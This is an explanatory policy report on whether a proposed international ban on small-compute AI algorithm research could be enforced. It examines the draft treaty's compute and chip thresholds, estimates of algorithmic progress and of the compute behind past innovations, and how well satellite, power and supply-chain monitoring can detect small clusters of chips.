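# Can a Ban on Small-Scale AI Algorithm Research Be Enforced?

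## What would a ban on small-scale AI research forbid?

A ban on small-scale AI research would prohibit work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable or cheaper to train, even when that work needs only a few people and a handful of computer chips. The idea belongs to a group of proposals for halting progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most of the measures in those proposals concern big data centres, which are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. The research ban concerns experiments that could run on hardware in a university basement and produce results that fit in a short paper or a conversation.

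The most detailed proposed ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit whose researchers argue that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that a halt to AI development would not hold without it.

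### Computing, data and algorithms

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through the network and correcting the numbers after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists computing power, data and algorithms as three inputs to progress.

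Engineers measure the computing in a training run by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The computing used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold each year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold each year.

An algorithm here is a recipe for training an AI model, covering how to arrange the network, how to correct its numbers, and in what order and mixture to feed it data. Algorithmic progress means finding better recipes, which reach the same capability with less computing or a higher capability with the same computing. The best-known example is the transformer, a network design from 2017 that underlies nearly all of today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

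### Why a limit on computing wears away

A government that wants to stop dangerous models could cap the size of training runs and monitor the data centres able to exceed the cap. But better training methods let developers produce an equally capable model with a smaller run, which may fall below the cap.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put a number on how fast this happens. They took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on the same few bodies of text, and fitted a formula for prediction error, L. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

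L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the count of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the remaining letters are constants to estimate. Error falls as N or D grows. The researchers then let N and D count for more each year, so that a 2023 model performs like a larger 2013 model trained on more text. The best fit implies that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Equivalently, it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. People in the treaty debate round the 2.7 up to three.

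Scher and colleagues argue from this figure that the smallest cluster of chips worth monitoring also shrinks threefold every year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, about 3,300 would be enough in a year and about 370 in three years. Eventually the chips in consumer computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They also worry that progress can come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, leaving inspectors no time to adjust, and that an approach to AI outside today's neural networks might need far less computing from the start.

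The threefold rate describes a period that ended in 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from large datasets. More recent estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took several levels of capability and tracked how the least computing needed to reach each one fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope implied a 16-fold reduction per year, and a subjectively weighted average implied 60-fold. It forecast a reduction of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 and gave a best guess of tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Barnett's *The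 Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for 10,000 chips to become 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 5.9 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess, all training | 10× | 2.8 years |
| MIRI, median, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2.3 years |
| MIRI, weighted average, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.6 years |

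The last column is calculated by assuming that the trend continues and that each gain works equally well at every scale. The highest figures come from the institute that drafted the treaty, but recent evidence also supports the low end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut the price of reaching a given test score by about a factor of three a year for models whose weights anyone can download.

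The assumption about scale is shakier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs at different scales and finds that the main gains grow with the amount of computing. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested innovations together reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. At the largest scales, the estimated reduction was a factor of thousands, and 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching to the transformer. The transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Part of the measured yearly progress may therefore come from growth in computing rather than a steady supply of new ideas, and that part would stop once a treaty froze the amount of computing allowed per run.

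This weakens the threefold argument but doesn't refute it. The small runs in that comparison use about ten million times less computing than the draft treaty's lowest threshold, and the large savings are extrapolated from experiments no bigger than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Researchers would also adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on computing might push them towards algorithms that make ever better use of small runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that computing drives the most advanced models, while technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it reduces the computing needed to match existing capabilities. Models that need less computing in this way are exactly what a cap on training has to guard against. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions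 to restrain AI for more than a few months. The slower estimates suggest a grace period of years, still far short of the decades that the treaty's drafters have in mind.

### The thresholds in the draft treaty

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3 and a hundredth of what the largest runs to date have used. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use only techniques from an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, since many of their weights are public and nobody can recall them.

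A second set of rules covers hardware. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility, and owners could not avoid the rule by splitting a cluster up or linking small ones together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The drafters also wanted a threshold that inspectors had some hope of enforcing, and they expect even this one to be difficult to enforce.

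The largest cluster that an owner may keep undeclared is 16 H100s. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and roughly twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. At half their 8-bit peak speed, the 16 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would cross the monitoring line of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, in breach of the rules, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the prohibited zone at 10²⁴ FLOP.

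That margin depends on the training methods. Sixteen H100s would need about six years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training with its original methods. After three years in which methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips would need 81 days, if the gains held at that size. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, they would need about two days. Only the treaty's research ban forbids the owner of such a small cluster from looking for these better methods, because the rules on chips and run sizes don't require approval for small test runs.

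### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft defines four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it takes to get there
- methods for spreading training over many sites outside monitored facilities, or for slipping under the FLOP thresholds
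- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Small-compute research, which needs at most about 16 top chips, falls mainly under the first two. An international office would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and banned work. States would also have to refrain from helping banned work, and under the draft, help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The drafters made this deliberately broad because a company in one country might employ a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third, and they want each of the three states to answer for its share.

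The treaty exempts narrow applications. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks remains legal, and the treaty encourages it, provided it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

Deciding what falls on which side would be hard. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, which would ordinarily count as an application. Small gains are also a problem, because a method that saves 5% of the computing is hardly a "dramatic" reduction, but 22 such gains in a year compound to the threefold rate that the ban is meant to stop. In their commentary, the drafters go further than their article and say that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, including the algorithms that a finished model uses when it answers questions.

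A second version of the article, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that raises capability or efficiency, along with all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and its text contains no exemption for applications. A ban this broad would leave less room to argue about what counts and give violators fewer excuses than a narrow one, but it would also restrict more science and make many more people potential violators.

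As of early December 2026, no country appears to have enacted or introduced a ban of this kind. The closest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders introduced on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor, as the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk, pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals, a new agency to monitor frontier systems, and a policy of seeking international agreements. In a statement, the office presented the measure as a pause on increasingly powerful AI "at home and around the world". Whether a pause on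 "advanced" development would cover a graduate student's experiment on eight chips depends on the bill's definitions. An earlier Senate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), targets data centers instead. MIRI's drafters say that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

### What enforcement would have to achieve

People who ask whether such a ban can be enforced often have different purposes in mind, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for another.

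Detection means learning that a particular violation has happened or is under way, for example that a specific group at a specific address ran banned experiments. This is ordinary work for police and intelligence services.

Rival states need verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) defines this broadly as anything that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping the rules. The United States could catch every private violator on its own soil and still leave China unsure whether a US government laboratory was doing the same work. As Barnett points out, even a state with no secret programme has to demonstrate that it has none, and it may refuse to open classified sites to prove it.

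Deterrence works on people who have not yet broken the rule. It depends on what they expect to happen if they do, so it can succeed even where detection is patchy. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on it, reasoning that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and that ending funding and publication would deter many of them before any inspection.

Containment begins after someone has discovered a banned method. A researcher who posts the method online is easy to detect, but by then thousands of people may have a copy. The draft therefore calls for each state to provide a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Scher is cautious about how long secrecy would last, because algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

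### Who might break the ban

Scher distinguishes three kinds of violator. The most formidable is a covert state project to build superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project. It would have professional security and perhaps hidden data centres. Inspectors might not know it existed, so intelligence agencies would have to find it first. A state that suspected a rival of running such a project might be tempted to start its own.

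Established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are the most skilled at this research, and they are well known and generally law-abiding. Under the treaty, they could keep serving their existing models but would have to stop research on better ones. Inspectors could place auditors in their offices and review their code, but would have difficulty telling forbidden experiments from legitimate work, because the two look much alike in these organisations.

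The remaining group is rogue academics and other researchers with modest resources, some of whom have ideological motives. Scher expects that if they make any progress, it will come slowly, through contributions from many individuals, or through a new paradigm. They have no declared site to inspect and no large power bill. The treaty would let them keep up to sixteen H100s unregistered, so an inspector who found the chips would still have to show what the owner had used them for.

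## How much computing does an algorithmic discovery need?

The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared. Whether that gap matters depends on what researchers can discover with so little hardware. If better training methods can be found only in large data centres, inspectors can monitor the research by monitoring those centres, but if a few chips are enough, much of it could go undetected.

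### What 36 past innovations used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used published papers to study how much computing algorithmic discoveries need. He listed 36 techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were the leading open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. The techniques include network designs, ways of cleaning data, lower-precision number formats and methods for splitting work among many chips.

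For each technique, Barnett estimated two quantities from the paper that introduced it. The first is the total FLOP used to train every model for the paper, including those trained only for comparison. The second is the hardware capacity, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed. The FLOP totals range from about 2 × 10¹⁸, for a memory-saving way to carry out one step of the transformer, to 3.85 × 10²³, for teaching a model to predict several word fragments at once.

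Nine of the 36 techniques, or 25%, needed negligible FLOP. Almost all of these rearrange a calculation so that it gives the same answer faster or with less memory. Because the answer is mathematically guaranteed to be the same, their inventors did not need to train a model to check that it still learned well. They could measure the speed by running a few steps on real hardware. Some of these tests still needed a lot of hardware. One method for coordinating big clusters was tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A cap on chips would have stopped that work, even though it used too little computing in total to exceed a cap on FLOP.

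Barnett also found that about half of the techniques would still have been possible if regulators had limited each one to the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

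The draft treaty's limits on training runs look even weaker when applied to this list. In 24 of the 36 cases, the paper's experiments used less than 10²² FLOP in total, so none of the runs would have needed approval. None of the 36 totals reached the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The result for chips is less certain. Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 techniques, and 14 of those 23 (61%) needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Ten of the 13 techniques with no hardware listed used more than 10²² FLOP, and most of those ten are recent work at large companies. If none of the 13 would have fitted on eight H100s, the share drops to 39%. On the other hand, the count ignores the fact that researchers with fewer chips can run them for longer.

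Experiments have also been growing. Excluding negligible cases, the FLOP used for an innovation rose 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38, and hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, far beyond any undeclared cluster. But researchers used this much computing while their employers were buying chips as fast as they could, so the figures don't show how little the researchers could have managed with. The biggest training runs grew faster still, so the experiments shrank relative to the models they were meant to improve.

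Discovery has taken more computing than Barnett's list shows. Papers seldom report failed attempts, and he calls his totals a lower bound on the computing that researchers actually used. He also left out later studies that tested whether a technique still worked in bigger models, the earlier research that each paper built on, and any unpublished findings from closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

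Leaving out post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned general patterns, may have the opposite effect, because that stage has usually needed much less computing. That may change, because developers now use a lot of computing to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, also cites signs that this method works badly or not at all in very small models. A model has to solve some of the problems by luck before it can learn from its successes. Forethought found no conclusive measurements either way.

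Companies produced 29 of the 36 techniques, including nine of the 14 that demonstrably fitted on eight H100s. This matters for a ban because small experiments have mostly taken place inside organisations that a regulator could identify, even though a university could have housed the hardware.

### The transformer in an afternoon

The transformer shows how small an important experiment can be. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original 2017 paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including training variants to see which parts of the design mattered. The researchers trained all of their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

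Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic rate is perhaps 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak. Eight H100s then deliver:

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At this rate, the whole set of experiments takes 12,500 seconds, or about 3.5 hours. The P100s would have needed about two weeks at the same utilisation. The paper's total compute is 1/250 of the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP.

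Failed attempts would add to the computing needed, but probably not enough to make the discovery impractical. If the team's unpublished experiments used 100 times as much computing as the published ones, eight H100s could still run all the experiments, published and unpublished, in just over two weeks. The scarce inputs in 2017 were the idea and people who knew enough to try it.

### Gains that grow with scale

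Counting techniques gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. To compare the importance of techniques, researchers use compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. A method with a threefold gain therefore reaches the same performance with a third of the computing.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured such gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and later revised. They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributed. Their test model was a modern transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. Most components contributed little. A newer function inside the network gave a 1.17-fold gain, a better way to encode word positions gave 1.44-fold,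 and the modern optimiser, the procedure that corrects the network's numbers, gave 1.67-fold.

These gains didn't multiply as expected. The separate estimates, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but when the team compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. This is probably because an old part may work worse in a new design than in the one it came from, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each new one adds. The result also weakens the worry that many small discoveries would defeat a ban by compounding. Twenty-two gains of 5% make a threefold improvement only if each keeps its full value when combined with the others.

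The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see how each improved with more computing. They fitted this formula, in which L is the prediction error, L₀ is the part of the error that no model can remove, and A and α are constants:

L − L₀ = A / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more computing cuts the removable error by 19% in a transformer and 14% in an LSTM. At equal error, the transformer's gain grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computing, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9-fold at a high error level and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 computing budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold.

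A second gain of this type came from a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule put too much of the budget into the network. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with a family of models that included Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain from this correction of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴.

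For the computing budgets of 2023, which the team puts at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer gives a 352-fold gain and the Chinchilla correction gives a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else they counted gives a combined 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the team compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

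The total depends heavily on curves fitted to small models, the largest a transformer with 29 million parameters. When the team widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes accounted for most of the total throughout. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if they were tuned as thoroughly as transformers have been.

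Some of what they left out could strengthen their case. They counted mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few of a network's many sub-networks handle each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that estimates the gain at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates it at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with the amount of computing.

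Data is a bigger omission. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with improvements in text collections between 2019 and 2025. On a simple reading of its result, most progress in pre-training from 2019 to 2024 came from better selection and cleaning of data. Epoch AI also thinks that data quality may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Small machines can test ways of filtering text, but the results may mislead. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering helps small training runs and hurts very large ones.

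Records of finished models are not enough to determine how much the gains depend on scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests of AI systems into a single measure of ability. They estimated that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. They warned that the rate might differ between small and large runs, but they had too little data to check.

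Using figures from the first version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculated how fast methods would have improved for someone who never used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The computing needed for a given result would have halved every 13 months, compared with every seven months for leading developers. Nearly all of the slower improvement also came from the transformer. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would work better than the treaty's drafters assume, which makes a research ban less necessary. It adds that a ban would work poorly if governments let training runs keep growing. For example, if nobody had found the transformer, even a clumsy version would stand out today because it would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at current scale.

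However, the treaty's caps are high relative to these experiments. The several-thousand-fold gain applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just above the monitoring threshold and well below the prohibited level. People who stayed within the limits could still get most of the benefit of another advance like the transformer.

### Where an idea starts and where it pays off

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. The researchers tested several innovations in two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable numbers, and counted how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model.

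| Change | Gain in the 50-million model | Gain in the 110-million model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and rotary encoding marks the position of each word. Both helped immediately. FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory, hardly changed the number of training steps but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. The last two changes simplify attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to one another, and both made the small models worse.

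The experiments support the authors' conclusion that hardware limits can't stop all progress, but they are weaker evidence that algorithmic changes divide cleanly into compute-independent and compute-dependent types. The combined gain from the supposedly independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent changes did better as the model grew but never beat the original model, so the claim that they help in larger models depends on other people's results. The team also stopped each run at 50,000 steps, when a full run would take about 600,000.

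Sanderson and colleagues help reconcile the two bodies of evidence by noting that their labels describe the scale at which an innovation delivers its main benefit, which may be far from the scale at which someone first thought of it. The transformer is the clearest example. Its advantage is largest in huge models, but its inventors could already see it on eight chips. Sanderson and colleagues compared the original paper's translation models with earlier ones of similar quality and estimated a gain of between 20-fold and 50-fold. In the MIT experiments, the transformer outperformed the LSTM even in models small enough to train on a laptop.

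The Chinchilla correction was much harder to find with little compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the old rule and the new one give almost the same result, so a researcher working at that size would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. Small experiments helped cause the mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their rule to models too small to reveal the right trend. Barnett estimates that the work that corrected it took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take more than six months to do that much computing, which is slow but possible.

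Sparse attention would have been even easier to miss. It roughly doubled the computing needed in the smaller of the two models that Sanderson and colleagues trained, so a researcher without access to a larger model might reasonably have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that other methods also look harmful in small tests but would help in big ones. A limit on computing would prevent researchers who obeyed it from discovering that such methods help.

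When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, people need a lot of computing to gain from the idea and to confirm that it works. They need that much to come up with the idea only when small experiments give no hint of the benefit. A hidden group with a few chips could find a promising design and still not know whether it works in a large model. Finding out would take a large training run, which inspectors are more likely to notice. But a state with a covert data centre could pick up the idea and test it for itself.

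### Recent results from small machines

Some recent methods have moved quickly from modest experiments to large models. In August 2024, researchers at DeepSeek published a way to keep the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model evenly busy without adding a penalty that interferes with learning. Their experiments took 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP by Barnett's estimate, or about ten days on eight H100s at 40% utilisation. Four months later, the company released DeepSeek-V3, which used the method in a training run about 1,000 times larger than all of those experiments combined. The original study needed little computing, but the researchers worked for a company that had a large cluster and a reason to try the method on it.

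The research on scale dependence is itself small-compute research. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Together, those chips have about the peak capacity of one H100, which cost around $31,000 in 2025. The researchers identified which past changes had mattered and advised developers to test new ones at several sizes, but they produced no new training method. Applying their curves to large models is still an extrapolation.

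The tests by Sanderson and colleagues were similarly modest, and the runs they report trained for up to about eight hours. One of the techniques they tested, rotary encoding, has held up at scale and is used in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its inventors needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP in 2021, equivalent to a little over eight hours on eight H100s. The 2025 paper by Sanderson and colleagues also recommends attention as the place to look for further large gains. An inspector would have to decide whether such advice counts as restricted research, even when the experiments behind it contain nothing new.

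### Does research run out of experiments?

A group with few chips could try to compensate with more thought, by designing better experiments, abandoning failures early and using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing computing. If it is below 1, the shortage of computing eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

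Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They were interested in whether AI systems could take over the work and speed it up without more chips, but the same number bears on human researchers who have lost access to chips. Their model combines research computing K and labour L into a total research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

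Here γ sets the weight on computing. The data covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate σ at 2.58.

They then replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments, those at close to full size, that a company could run. These experiments use more computing as models grow, so a company can buy more chips every year and still run no more of them. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a missing experiment.

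Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for OpenAI's 2024 split between research and training spending and applied it to every company in every year. Using one ratio weakens the second estimate most, because it in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute is not a tight bottleneck on AI progress. Estimates of σ from other industries, such as 0.7 for American manufacturing, imply that unlimited researchers with today's chips could speed up AI progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because AI researchers can get more out of fixed equipment in ways that manufacturers can't. For example, a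 better algorithm lets them run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips. He puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, but stresses that nobody has tested the formulas behind these estimates over such large changes.

Davidson also disputes the idea that algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer full-size experiments. If those experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. The MIT findings weaken this argument, because if much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scale, it could have stayed steady even as new discoveries became rarer.

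The disagreement has large consequences for a ban. Suppose a company's H100s for experiments were cut from 16,000 to 16, but it kept all its staff. The table shows the formula's results for that case, with equal weights on computing and labour.

| Elasticity σ | Where the value comes from | Research effort left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting all research computing | 33% |
| 1 | Upper end of Davidson's range | 3% |
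| 0.83 | Lower end of Davidson's range | 1% |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 0.5% |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting near-frontier experiments, rounded to zero | 0.1% |

In every row except the top one, losing the chips cuts research effort by at least 97%. Even on Davidson's fairly optimistic view of how much computing thought can replace, a small group remains far behind a company with a large cluster. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. Giving computing that weight lowers the second row from 3% to 1%.

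Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on computing mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They write that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but that developers already make some predictions from very small runs and may learn to make better ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the question directly by giving researchers computing budgets at random and comparing what they discover. A trial with budgets of 16 chips and 1,000 chips would provide better evidence about the treaty's threshold than any existing estimate.

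The near-frontier argument, that experiments must be close in size to the model researchers want to improve, also has different implications once a treaty is in force. Someone trying to beat the largest models of 2026 from a basement would have almost no useful experiments to run, but someone trying to get more out of runs below 10²² FLOP would have plenty. At about a week per run, sixteen H100s could complete around 50 full-size experiments a year, or thousands at a hundredth of the size.

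## Can monitoring of AI chips catch small experiments?

Experiments need chips, and chips use electricity, give off heat and appear in sales records. Inspectors could use these traces to look for undeclared hardware and could also monitor what declared hardware is doing. Both approaches work far better on large clusters than on the handful of chips that researchers used to first test many of today's AI methods.

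### What gives a data centre away

An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about one kilowatt, nearly all of which turns into heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock, plus enough cooling to remove that much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates how power use and heat become harder to detect as a cluster shrinks.

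A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd from a satellite. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and a cluster of 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by a packaged air-conditioning unit, a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

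| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Easy | 0.1 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Probably fairly easy | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Quite difficult below this size | 117 days |
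| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | Challenging | 2 years |

The last two columns come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their 8-bit peak speed. Their ratings are informal judgements, but the little evidence available is consistent with them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

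Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady 10 MW load is visible to the utility, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A steady 100 kW load could belong to any of millions of American businesses, and 16 H100s use about a sixth as much. Owners can also generate their own power. Internet traffic is little help, because the large volumes of data exchanged during training stay on the cluster's internal network.

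All of this assumes that no owner is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an owner were, inspectors could not rule out facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

### Following chips from the factory

Sales records can lead inspectors to chips in an ordinary-looking building. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and others unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

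A million H100s would fill 62,500 clusters of the largest size that the draft treaty lets people keep undeclared. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Smuggling makes the records even less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

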